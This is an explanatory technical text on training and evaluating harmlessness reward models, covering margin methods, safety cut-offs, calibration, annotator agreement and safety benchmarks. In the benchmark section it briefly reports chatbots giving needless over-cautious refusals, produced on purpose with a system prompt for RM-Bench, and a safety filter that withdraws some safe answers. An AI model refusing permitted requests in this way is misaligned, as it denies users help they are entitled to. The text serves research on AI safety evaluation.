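A judge that rates harm more accurately should also pick better answers in best-of-n sampling. Feng and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter chatbot write 32 to 256 answers to each of 100 PKU questions, and GPT-4 compared the answers that different judges picked. With 128 or 256 answers, the LEGEND judges led the judges trained without a margin by 7 to 14 percentage points. They led the ensemble judges by only about 3 points, or about three of the 100 questions.

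With 32 or 64 answers to choose from, the LEGEND judges sometimes lost. Feng and colleagues read these cases and found that, for harmful questions, the LEGEND judge had picked harmless but irrelevant answers. GPT-4 preferred the other judge's answers, which were more relevant but potentially harmful.

A harmlessness judge should prefer an irrelevant answer to a harmful one, but the result still shows what such a judge learns from these data. Chehbouni and colleagues found that many chosen answers in Anthropic's data are harmless only because the chatbot failed to respond properly. A larger margin on such pairs would teach the judge to reward these failures more strongly. Mixing in some helpfulness pairs, as Meta did, is a more promising remedy than adjusting the margin.

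### Larger margins for harder pairs

Ensembles and LEGEND give the largest margins to the clearest pairs. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the largest margins to pairs with similar responses and small score gaps, arguing that a judge overfits easy pairs and neglects difficult ones.

For each batch, the method compares every chosen response i with every rejected response j, including those that belong to other prompts, and computes a cost:

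C_ij = γ · S_ij + (1 − γ) · (1 − σ(Δ_ij))

S_ij is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Δ_ij is the difference between the two scores, and γ sets how much each part counts. Values of γ around 0.5 worked best. With γ = 0.5, if A and B have a similarity of 0.9 and a score difference of 0.8, the cost is 0.45 + 0.5 · 0.31 ≈ 0.61. Two responses with a similarity of 0.5 and a score difference of 3 have a cost of 0.27.

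The method then solves an optimal transport problem, which means finding the cheapest way to match one set of items to another. The solution is a table of weights T_ij that says how much of each chosen response to match with each rejected one. The margin of pair i is the weighted sum of its costs:

m_i = Σ_j T_ij · C_ij

The margin of the dog pair therefore depends partly on the other pairs in its batch. The scale of the margin is unclear. The paper gives each of the N responses a weight of 1/N, and no cost exceeds 1. If the code follows this exactly, the margin can't exceed 1/N, or about 0.016 in a batch of 64, which would hardly affect training. The code may rescale the margin, so developers should check the actual values before they rely on the method.

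Li and colleagues didn't train on harmlessness data, but they report RewardBench's Safety score. Their small model, trained on 40,000 general preference pairs, scored 80.8, compared with 59.9 without a margin and 56.8 with a constant margin of 1. They took the two comparison scores from an earlier paper instead of repeating the runs, so differences in setup may explain part of the lead. The gain was much smaller for a stronger 8-billion-parameter model trained on the public pairs that Liu and colleagues had collected. It scored 92.1, against 90.6 for Liu and colleagues' own model of that size.

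The drawback for harmlessness data is that this method sets its largest margins on mislabelled pairs and on close calls, whose gaps should stay small. Li and colleagues' noise test is somewhat reassuring. With 20% label noise in the training data, their judge reached 81.8% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 72.9% without a margin and 77.6% with a constant one. But random errors are spread evenly over all pairs, while real disagreement is concentrated on the close ones, which get the largest margins.

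### Margins from the probability of the text

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use a different sign of confidence. Their judge keeps the layer that predicts the next word, so it can also estimate how likely a given response is. The Act-Adaptive Margin compares the two responses in a pair:

m = generation loss of the rejected response − generation loss of the chosen response

The generation loss is the negative log-probability of the text, so it is high for text the model is unlikely to write. If the loss is 2.3 for the rejected response and 1.8 for the chosen one, the margin is 0.5. If the model assigns the rejected response a higher probability, the margin is negative and the label has less effect on training. To preserve the model's ability to write, training adds the generation loss to the ranking loss with a weight of 0.01.

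Fang and colleagues built the judge for chatbots that play fictional characters, and trained it on fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of two qualities. Without a margin, it agreed with people on which reply better fits the character's background in 56.5% of pairs, and on which is more engaging in 55.1%. Adding the margin alone raised these figures to 65.0% and 61.5%. Also adding the generation loss raised them to 68.6% and 66.4%.

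These gains are large, but they start from a baseline barely better than guessing and don't cover safety. The method assumes that a model that writes good responses will also assign high probability to good responses. For harmlessness, this is plausible if the judge starts from a chat model with safety training, because such a model rarely writes harmful answers. A model without that training might assign the harmful answer a higher probability and set a margin that favors it.

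Length also affects the margin, because the printed formula adds up the loss over all tokens and refusals are often much shorter than the answers they replace. If both have a loss of 2 per token, a 50-token refusal has a total loss of 100 and a 150-token harmful answer has a total loss of 300, so the margin would be 200 because of length alone. Anyone who applies the method to harmlessness pairs should divide each loss by the number of tokens.

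### One response under two rules

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a reward model that takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation, so a developer can change the policy without retraining. To teach the model to follow the policy, the researchers score the *same* response under a strict rule and a lenient one, and use a margin to separate the two scores.

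For the dog question, a lenient rule might forbid only instructions for hurting animals, and a strict rule might also forbid encouragement. Response B encourages hurting the dog without giving details, so it breaks only the strict rule and should score lower under it.

One language model lists the types of violation within a category such as violence and ranks them by severity. Another is told to write rules that forbid the most severe types and allow the rest. Since models don't always follow such instructions, the researchers test each pair of rules with a safety classifier. They take the responses that the classifier marks unsafe under the lenient rule and count how many it also marks unsafe under the strict one. They keep the pair only if they can be 95% confident that the true share exceeds 95%. Even with no exceptions, a pair needs at least 59 such responses to pass. People who checked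 100 of the surviving pairs agreed with the intended order in 85% of cases.

The score is the log-odds that the model calls the response safe, and the loss is again the logistic form:

loss = −log σ(score under the lenient rule − score under the strict rule − m)

(The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would teach the model to score responses higher under stricter rules. This looks like a mistake, and anyone who copies the formula should check the sign.)

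Here the order of the two rules is set automatically, but the developer still has to choose m. A single value suits some responses better than others. For example, both rules forbid a response that gives detailed instructions for hurting the dog, but the loss still penalizes scores that are less than m apart.

The finished model reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 94.6% on CoSApien and 75.8% on DynaBench, which test whether a model can apply changing safety policies. Removing the strict and lenient pairs from training made the model's confidence less accurate. This supports using the pairs, but it doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the comparison itself.

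### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs besides the pairs | Extra cost | Evidence on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several reward models | Training each model | Gains of 1.5 to 2.0 points with three models |
| Batch average | Nothing | Almost none | Only on data that also cover helpfulness |
| LEGEND | A language model that doesn't refuse, and about 500 harmful requests | About 20 minutes for 12,000 pairs | Gains of 1.3 to 1.6 points |
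| APLOT | Nothing | A matching problem for every batch | Higher Safety scores after training on general data |
| Act-Adaptive Margin | A judge that can still generate text | An extra loss term | None |
| Strict and lenient rules | Written policies, and models to write and check the rules | Creating the rule pairs | High F1 scores for the method as a whole |

LEGEND is the sensible method to try first for a developer who has only public harmlessness pairs, because it takes little compute and Feng and colleagues tested it on this kind of data. An ensemble makes more sense for someone who also wants to find wrong labels. The configurable model is worth the effort mainly when the safety policy will change.

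Any trial should include two controls that are missing from the LEGEND experiments. One is a constant margin of 0.55, the average of LEGEND's ten values, and the other is a run with LEGEND's margins shuffled among the pairs. If the shuffled margins do as well as the real ones, the developer can skip the annotation. The test set also has to be larger than 662 pairs. If two judges disagree on 10% of the pairs, it takes about 1,700 test pairs just to distinguish a gain of 1.5 points from sampling noise.

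## Turning scores into safe or unsafe verdicts

The margin affects only the difference between two scores, whatever its size. That difference is enough to pick the less harmful of two responses, but a chat service deciding whether to show a single response needs a cut-off score below which it treats responses as unsafe. Training on pairs doesn't provide that cut-off.

### Why pairs leave the zero point open

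Suppose that, for the barking dog question, one judge scores response A 2.0 and response B 0.5, while another scores them −1.0 and −2.5. The second judge's scores are both 3 points lower, so the gap between A and B is still 1.5. For any given margin, both forms of the loss depend only on this gap, so the two judges have the same loss. With m = 3, for example, the hinge loss is 1.5 and the logistic loss is 1.70 for both. But with a cut-off of zero, the first judge passes both responses and the second blocks both. Since A is safe and B is unsafe, each judge gets one response wrong.

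If the constant were the same for every prompt, a developer could label a few hundred responses and move the cut-off to the right place. But the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Say another user asks how to read a neighbour's email. Response C suggests guessing the password from the names of the neighbour's pets, and response D suggests tricking the neighbour with a fake login page. Annotators choose C as less harmful, but both are unsafe. If the judge gives C 2.0 and D 0.5, the same scores as A and B, it can still have a low loss on both pairs, but no cut-off can pass A and block C.

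Real judges are not quite this arbitrary, because the same weights score every prompt. Similar prompts tend to get similar constants, and wording typical of rejected responses lowers the score wherever it appears. The zero point therefore carries some information, but the loss does not constrain where it falls.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. If people's preferences can be observed only through comparisons, there may be no true numerical reward beyond the order of the responses. This seems too pessimistic for harmlessness, because people can also say whether a single response is acceptable. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds this judgement to the model as an "outside option", which people choose when they reject a response. The reward is the log-odds that people choose the response over the outside option,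 so a positive reward means the response is acceptable and a negative one means it is not. The method subtracts the same amount from the reward of every response to a prompt, so their order stays the same.

### Llama 2's extra loss term

Safety labels are a simpler way to supply the missing information. Touvron and colleagues used Meta's labels to add a term to the ranking loss. This term trains the judge to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. They then used Meta's safety test set to compare judges trained with and without the term. They counted a response as unsafe if its raw score was negative, which is equivalent to a score below 0.5 after the sigmoid.

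| Measure | Pairs only | With safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses caught (recall) | 73.0% | 90.4% |
| Average pairwise accuracy | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy, safe chosen and unsafe rejected | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |

The judge trained on pairs alone caught 73% of the unsafe responses, although its loss doesn't set a zero point. One likely reason is that scores start near zero, and training raises the chosen response's score as strongly as it lowers the rejected one's. Chosen responses therefore tend to end up above zero and rejected ones below. This gives the right verdicts when a pair has one safe and one unsafe response, but not when both are unsafe, as in 35% of Meta's pairs.

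With the labels, the judge missed just under 10% of unsafe responses, down from 27%. This higher recall doesn't prove that the verdicts improved, because lowering every score by the same amount would also raise recall while causing more false alarms, which the ablation doesn't report. The pairwise results are more reassuring because such a shift can't change them. Pairwise accuracy rose slightly in all three groups, so the labels at least didn't make the judge worse at ranking. The gain was smallest on pairs with two unsafe responses, where the labels are identical and don't indicate which response is worse.

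### The Safe RLHF cost model

Dai and colleagues use the same idea in their cost model and give the loss in full. The model outputs a cost instead of a harmlessness score, so higher means more harmful, and anything above zero counts as unsafe. For a pair in which annotators found one response more harmful than the other, the loss is

loss = −log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more · C_more) − log σ(s_less · C_less)

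C is the cost of a response, and s is its safety label, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless.

- The term −log σ(C_more − C_less) is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with the more harmful response in the winner's place.
- The term −log σ(s_more · C_more) applies the label of the more harmful response. If the label is +1, the term shrinks as the cost rises above zero. If it is −1, because both responses are harmless, the term shrinks as the cost falls below zero.
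- The term −log σ(s_less · C_less) does the same for the less harmful response.

Dai and colleagues show that the label terms, like the ranking loss, follow from the Bradley–Terry model. The derivation uses an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labelling a response harmful amounts to saying that it is more harmful than the borderline response, and labelling it harmless amounts to saying that it is less harmful. Each label is therefore one more comparison, and nobody has to write the borderline response. Because its cost is zero for every prompt, it also gives the costs a shared reference point across prompts, which ordinary pairs can't do.

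The table shows the effect on the two example pairs. The gap is 1.5 in every row, so the rows differ only in how high or low the costs are.

| Cost of the less and the more harmful response | Ranking term, either pair | Label terms, dog pair (A safe, B unsafe) | Label terms, email pair (both unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 and −0.5 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 3.10 |
| −0.75 and 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
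| 1.0 and 2.5 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.39 |

The ranking term is the same in every row. The label terms push the dog pair's costs to opposite sides of zero and both of the email pair's costs above zero, so A and C no longer get the same score.

Labels and rankings don't conflict, because two costs can be any distance apart on the same side of zero. A developer could therefore subtract a margin inside the ranking term, which Dai and colleagues don't do, and D could still score well above C with both on the unsafe side. But the margin would make the costs more extreme, so the sigmoid of a response's cost would probably overstate how certain the model should be that the response is harmful.

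From the second round on, Dai and colleagues also added a penalty of 0.01 times the squared cost to stabilise training. Such a penalty sets a zero point even without labels, but not a useful one, because it favours putting the two costs in each pair at equal distances on either side of zero. That would make C count as safe.

The researchers trained one cost model in each of three rounds, and a "unified" one on data from all three.

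| Accuracy on test data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the two responses | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Safe or unsafe verdict | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

The drop in verdict accuracy after the first round probably comes from the harder prompts that the researchers added starting in the second round. About 85% is therefore a more realistic expectation than 96% for a judge that people are trying to get around.

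The position of zero also looks about right. The unified model placed the original Alpaca chatbot's answers almost evenly on both sides of zero, and crowdworkers had marked 53% of them as harmful. (Matching totals don't guarantee that the model and the crowdworkers flagged the same answers.)

In reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues use the zero point to set a limit on average cost. They train the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below this limit, which was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. A limit of 0 is weak, because half the responses could still be harmful. A limit of −3 can also let harmful responses through. If nine responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which is within the limit.

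A fixed zero also lets other researchers interpret a single average score. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots using the released unified cost model, with harmlessness as the negative of the cost. Among the chatbots built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the one trained with Safe RLHF averaged 5.04, and one trained with a method called BFPO averaged −1.58, which is on the harmful side of zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked the two in the same order. But the Perspective API, a Google tool that detects toxic language, gave the BFPO chatbot a slightly lower harm score, 0.053 against 0.065. A zero point is valid only for the standard of harm used to label the training data, and a polite answer to a dangerous question can be safe by one standard and harmful by another.

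### Training on single responses only

A developer might drop the pairs altogether and train on safety labels alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, but its safety reward model on individual responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. The safety model scores the whole output, including the chatbot's reasoning, whereas the helpfulness model scores only the final answer.

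There is a good case for treating harmlessness differently from helpfulness, because a safety guideline defines a border that helpfulness naturally lacks. Labelling is also simpler, because annotators read one response at a time and every response is usable, even if the chatbot would give nearly the same answer again. The judge also doesn't train on pairs of safe responses, on which Meta's pairwise judge was little more accurate than chance.

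The developer loses information about severity. B and a response with detailed instructions for hurting the dog both get the label "unsafe", so the training loss does not favor scoring them differently. The judge may still give the worse response a lower score because it is more obviously unsafe, but that difference would reflect certainty, not severity. A subtle error in medical advice may be far more dangerous than a mild insult that clearly violates the guidelines, yet be harder to spot.

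This loss matters most in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's training method samples 16 answers to each question and converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages that answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Subtracting the average removes any constant added to every score, so the zero point has no effect here. In a group of two, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do −1.0 and −2.5. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale, so scores of 0.02 and 0.01 give +1 and −1 too. If all the answers to a question are unsafe and a classifier gives them nearly equal scores, tiny and possibly meaningless differences determine which answer training encourages. Training depends on the order within the group, and pairs provide direct evidence of that order.

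Dai and colleagues tried something similar, replacing the cost model with the output of a safety classifier. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting chatbot was much less harmless than one trained with the full cost model. This was a single experiment with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot and a different training algorithm, but the result is consistent with the earlier evidence. For a simple filter, single-response labels are enough and cheaper to collect. A judge that will also rank responses or train a chatbot should learn from both labels and pairs, as the configurable reward model in the previous section does.

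### Choosing the cut-off

Even a judge trained with safety labels needs a considered cut-off, because zero is the right place only if a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed harm is k times as bad, it pays to flag a response whenever the probability that it is unsafe exceeds

1 / (1 + k)

With k = 10, that is 9%. If a judge's score is the log-odds that a response is safe, the cut-off is log k, which rises from 0 at k = 1 to 2.30 at k = 10.

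To choose a cut-off, a developer needs safety labels on held-out responses, preferably from the chatbot that the judge will monitor. The developer uses half of these responses to choose the cut-off and the other half to test it, because the error rates on the first half will look slightly too low. The developer then counts the errors at several cut-offs. The following table uses invented numbers to show the results for 1,000 responses at one cut-off.

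| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| People say unsafe (100) | 80 | 20 |
| People say safe (900) | 45 | 855 |

The recall is 80%. The precision, the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Suppose a stricter cut-off catches 92 of the unsafe responses but flags 135 safe ones, and the strictest catches 97 but flags 270 safe ones.

| Cut-off | Missed harms | False alarms | Total cost if k = 3 | Total cost if k = 10 |
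|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 45 | 105 | 245 |
| Stricter | 8 | 135 | 159 | 215 |
| Strictest | 3 | 270 | 279 | 300 |

The stricter cut-off catches 12 more harms but raises 90 more false alarms, or 7.5 per extra harm caught, so it is worth using only if k is above 7.5. Moving from there to the strictest cut-off adds 27 false alarms for each extra harm caught. Many developers can judge whether blocking 27 good answers to stop one bad one is reasonable, even though few can say exactly how bad a missed harm is.

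Meta's cut-off shows how much k depends on the use. In RLHF, Touvron and colleagues used the safety score as the chatbot's reward on prompts they had tagged as risky, and for any response whose safety score was below 0.15 after the sigmoid. All other responses got the helpfulness score. At this cut-off, the judge had 89% precision but caught only 55% of unsafe responses. If the sigmoid of the score is the probability that a response is safe, a cut-off of 0.15 implies that a false alarm is almost six times as bad as a missed harm. That would be a strange choice for a filter in front of users, but it makes more sense here because the safety score already decides the reward on risky prompts, and on other prompts a false alarm would give a good answer a low reward.

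Precision also depends on how common unsafe responses are. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety data are unsafe. If the test set has the same mix, a precision of 89% means that the judge flags about 5% of safe responses. With the same error rates on 10,000 responses from ordinary users, of which 100 are unsafe, the judge would catch 55 unsafe responses and flag about 530 safe ones, so its precision would be only 9%. The real figure should be higher, because most ordinary responses are easier to recognise as safe than answers to adversarial prompts, but a developer can't assume that precision measured on an adversarial test set will hold in ordinary use.

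The rule with k requires probabilities, and a judge's scores often need correcting before they can serve as such. Training with a margin makes them too extreme, for instance. The usual remedy after training, Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and b to the held-out labels:

P(unsafe) = σ(a − b · score)

Here a moves the zero point and b changes the scale. The developer can check the fit by grouping responses with similar predictions. In the group with a predicted risk of about 20%, people should have marked about a fifth of the responses as unsafe. Counting errors at each cut-off, as in the tables above, doesn't require calibration, but calibrated probabilities make it easy to change k later.

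Platt scaling can't substitute for training with labels because it applies the same formula to every score. If a judge trained on pairs scores two responses 2.0, Platt scaling gives both the same probability. It can correct a zero point that is off by the same amount for every prompt, but not one that varies between prompts.

### Checking each category of harm

A cut-off that works well on average may work badly for a particular kind of harm. The filter in DeepSeek's chat service is an example, although it is a prompted judge and not a reward model. If a user's message matches a list of risky keywords, another DeepSeek model checks the conversation against written safety standards, and the service can withdraw the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* tests the chatbot with and without this filter on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o classed each answer as unsafe, safe or a rejection. To be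 classed as safe, an answer had to engage with the question and point out its risks.

In the table, the safe answers lost are the rise in rejections minus the fall in unsafe answers, in percentage points.

| Category | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Safe answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 19.7% | 9.1% | 2.8 |
| Illegal behaviour | 28.9% | 6.6% | 8.2 |
| Harmful behaviour | 32.5% | 13.0% | 3.5 |
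| Ethical issues | 16.9% | 6.9% | 2.5 |
| All questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.0 |

Overall, the filter removes two thirds of the unsafe answers, but it also removes 5 percentage points of safe ones. It is much stricter about illegal behaviour than about harmful behaviour, which includes self-harm, threats and privacy violations. For harmful behaviour, 13% of answers are still unsafe, and the filter removes few safe ones. If the developer considers these harms at least as serious as illegal behaviour, the standard for them should be stricter.

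With a reward model, the equivalent is a separate cut-off for each category. This requires many more labels and a way to recognise each response's category. If the judge catches 80 of 100 unsafe responses, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about ±8 points. Those 100 responses would come to about seven for each of the 14 categories in the PKU data, which is far too few. Even if a judge catches all 30 unsafe responses in a category, its true miss rate could be as high as 10%. It is better to collect extra labels for the few categories where a miss would be most serious, and to use one cut-off for the rest.

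The cut-off applies only to the judge it was chosen for. Retraining on new pairs can shift all the scores without changing pairwise accuracy, so the usual accuracy test won't show that an old cut-off no longer works. The developer has to choose it again on fresh labels each time the judge changes, and check it whenever the chatbot changes.

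## Measuring agreement with human judgements

The usual test of a harmlessness judge is its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it prefers the response that people labelled less harmful. Random guessing gets 50%, but 100% is out of reach because people disagree about harm and the labels reflect this. An accuracy of 70% may be poor or close to the best achievable, depending on how often two people would choose the same response.

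### How often people agree

Reliable figures for how often people agree about harmlessness are hard to find. Bai and colleagues compared the choices of Anthropic's researchers with those of its crowdworkers on about 320 test pairs, and the two groups agreed about 63% of the time. The pairs covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. With a sample of this size, the agreement rate is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

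OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other more often than Anthropic's crowdworkers did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that pairs of labellers who produced training data made the same choice 72.6% of the time, and pairs from a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. They were judging general preference, not harm. OpenAI also looked for people who were good at spotting potentially harmful outputs, whereas Anthropic mainly checked how well its crowdworkers wrote and didn't filter them by agreement.

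The 90% that Dai and colleagues required for each batch of PKU labels is a different measure, the share of finished labels that a researcher approved. People probably approve a plausible label more readily than they would choose it themselves.

### The highest accuracy a judge can reach

Suppose that for every pair, a share q of raters prefers the more popular response. Two independent raters then agree with probability

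a = q² + (1 − q)²

The best possible judge always picks the more popular response, so it matches a single rater's label with probability q. Solving for q gives the ceiling:

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two people make errors independently and equally often, and agree 63% of the time, each is right (1 + √0.26) / 2, or 75.5%, of the time. A judge that makes no errors of its own would match one person's labels at that same rate, so a judge can match the labels more often than people match each other. Bai and colleagues found a similar gap on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where their reward model reached 86% and people averaged 75%.

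The formula assumes that all pairs are equally difficult, which is never true. At the other extreme, raters might be unanimous on 26% of pairs and split evenly on the other 74%. They would agree 63% of the time (0.26 + 0.74 / 2), and the best judge would also get only 63%, because it can only guess on the even splits. For the same agreement rate, any other mixture gives the best judge a score between those in these two cases. If d = 2q − 1, then d is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous pair. The agreement rate is (1 + average of d²) / 2, and the best judge's score is (1 + average of d) / 2. The average of d lies between the average of d² and the square root of that average.

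| Two raters agree | Ceiling if pairs are unanimous or evenly split | Ceiling if all pairs are equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 72.6% | 72.6% | 84% |
| 77.3% | 77.3% | 87% |

Harmlessness data are probably closer to the middle column than general preference data are. Nearly everyone will prefer response A to response B in the barking dog pair, but when both responses are acceptable, the choice may be close to random.

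Anthropic's 63% is the agreement rate between researchers and crowdworkers, so crowdworkers may agree with each other more or less often than that. If the researchers always gave the same answer and each crowdworker matched it 63% of the time, two crowdworkers would agree on 0.63² + 0.37² = 53% of pairs. If the two groups had different standards, the crowdworkers might agree with each other much more often than 63%. Meta's safety judge matched 74.7% of Anthropic's harmlessness labels, so the ceiling for those pairs must be at least about that high, and by the same formula, two crowdworkers must agree on at least 62% of them.

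Even this inference assumes that the raters are interchangeable. About 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of Anthropic's data, and they wrote their own side of the conversations. A judge might recognise a prolific crowdworker's style and learn that person's preferences, which would let it exceed the ceiling without getting any better at judging harm. Developers can rule this out by testing the judge on labels from people who contributed nothing to the training data, as OpenAI did with its separate group.

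Collecting several labels per pair also raises the highest accuracy a judge can reach. If each rater picks the more popular response 75.5% of the time, the majority of three raters picks it 85% of the time and the majority of five 90%. A perfect judge, which always picks the more popular response, would match the majority label equally often. Extra raters don't raise accuracy on evenly split pairs, but they do show that those pairs have no clear winner.

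### What Meta's accuracy figures mean

Meta's safety judge is still the most thoroughly documented case, although it dates from 2023. The table compares it with the helpfulness judge, which Meta trained mostly on other data but also on some safety pairs.

| Test pairs | Safety judge | Helpfulness judge |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Meta safety, better | 76.3% | 73.2% |
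| Meta safety, slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Meta safety, negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| Meta safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |

Specialising in safety seems to raise accuracy by only 1.7 points across all of Meta's safety pairs. On the clearest pairs, though, the safety judge makes just over half as many errors (5.7% against 10.1%). A developer who looked only at the average could easily conclude that a separate safety judge isn't worth training.

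The average depends heavily on the mix of pairs. With the shares and group accuracies from the earlier sections, it works out as follows:

0.18 × 94.3 + 0.47 × 56.9 + 0.35 × 59.9 ≈ 64.7

This is almost exactly the reported 64.5%, so the average mostly reflects pairs of two safe or two unsafe responses, where the judge's accuracy is near chance. If the chatbot improved until 90% of pairs contained two safe responses, with 5% in each of the other groups, the same judge would score 59%. It would score 94% on a test of only safe-against-unsafe pairs.

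The mix probably also explains much of the 10-point accuracy gap between Meta's pairs and Anthropic's. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, while Meta kept pairs that annotators had marked as negligibly better or unsure, and the judge gets only 55.3% of those right. Accuracies from different datasets are therefore weak evidence of which judge is better.

It is less clear whether 56.9% on pairs of safe responses is a failure. If two annotators agree on 55% of such pairs, the best possible accuracy is at most 66%, and the judge has already learned a good part of what it can. If they agree on 80%, the best possible accuracy is at least 80%, and the judge falls well short of it. Touvron and colleagues report that annotators agree more on clearly different responses than on similar ones, but give no rates for the three groups.

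For comparison, GPT-4 matched 58.1% of Meta's safety labels. This is a weak baseline because its prompt only asked it to choose the best answer and didn't mention safety. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model, matched 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness labels. This is far below chance, so the model tends to pick the more harmful answer, presumably because that answer is more helpful.

### Checking the scores themselves

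Pairwise accuracy counts a score gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 5, so it doesn't measure whether the size of the scores means anything. To test this, Touvron and colleagues at Meta had three annotators rate the quality of individual responses on a seven-point scale, then plotted the reward model's average score at each rating. They concluded that the scores were well calibrated and that they could use them to assess single responses.

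The result is encouraging because the ratings cover responses to many different prompts. A ranking loss doesn't force scores for different prompts onto a common scale, yet they seem to have ended up roughly on one. However, the final judge's 64.5% accuracy matches that of the version trained with safety labels, so the labels may explain much of the result, and a judge trained on pairs alone might do worse.

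A rising average is also weak evidence that the model ranks individual responses correctly, since their scores can be far from the average for their rating. Suppose that responses rated 3 have an average score of 0.3 and responses rated 5 an average of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both groups. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a response rated 3 will outscore a response rated 5 about one time in five. Averages like these are good enough for comparing versions of a chatbot, but not for deciding whether to show a particular answer.

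A second test uses the score gaps and needs no new labels. The developer groups held-out pairs by the size of the gap and checks how often people chose the higher-scoring response in each group. For a gap of Δ, this share should be σ(Δ), which is 80% when Δ is 1.39. Bai and colleagues found a very close match for a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident: people agreed with it a little more often than its gaps predicted. A judge trained with a margin will tend to be over-confident.

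Bai and colleagues also measured accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that it fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest this is because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. This is consistent with Meta's pairs becoming harder to rank as its chatbot improved.

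### How the benchmarks decide which response is better

Public benchmarks let developers compare judges on the same pairs. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, tests judges on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and RM-Bench. The safety parts of these benchmarks mostly test whether a judge prefers the response that fits a definition of a correct answer set in advance, rather than the response that people picked as less harmful.

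The original *RewardBench* (2024) takes 404 of its safety cases from XSTest, a collection of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound alarming. The better response is a full or partial refusal for the 154 harmful prompts and a compliant answer for the 250 harmless ones.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by having the judge pick the best of four responses, so guessing scores 25%. The safety part has 450 prompts, each with one response that declines and three that comply. In one example, a user wants instructions for building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response explains the health risks and refuses. GPT-4o sorted the responses using written rubrics, and the researchers checked every case by hand. Because most recent chatbots refused correctly, the researchers had to use deliberately unsafe models and jailbreaks to get enough bad responses.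 They also left out categories in which people disagree about what a chatbot should do, which makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the cases on which a judge is most likely to differ from people.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge's preference stays the same when the style of the responses changes. Its safety part has 284 prompts that a chatbot should refuse and 157 that it should answer. GPT-4o wrote the good responses. For the bad ones, the researchers gave GPT-4o an over-cautious system prompt to get needless refusals, and used an uncensored Llama model to get harmful answers. Human annotators then verified the responses.

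Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each style of the better response with each style of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "hard" comparisons, the worse response has the more elaborate style, so a correct refusal of about 25 tokens may be compared with a harmful answer of more than 400. One of the best reward models at the time got 46.6% of the hard comparisons right across all subjects, not only safety, which is below chance. Part of the safety test may be too easy, because GPT-4o wrote the refusals and another model wrote the harmful answers, so a judge could sometimes pick the right response by recognising GPT-4o's writing.

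*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) comes closest to measuring degrees of harm. It contains responses from 14 language models to 1,021 prompts, which cover 12 kinds of harm and come mostly from real conversations. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo listed five features that a good answer should have, then graded each response on a five-point scale. This method allows for differences that a refusal test misses. For instance, a request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while a message about self-harm also calls for care. *RMB* leaves out pairs of responses whose grades differ by 2.5 points or more, because those would be too easy, and includes pairs in which both responses are harmless.

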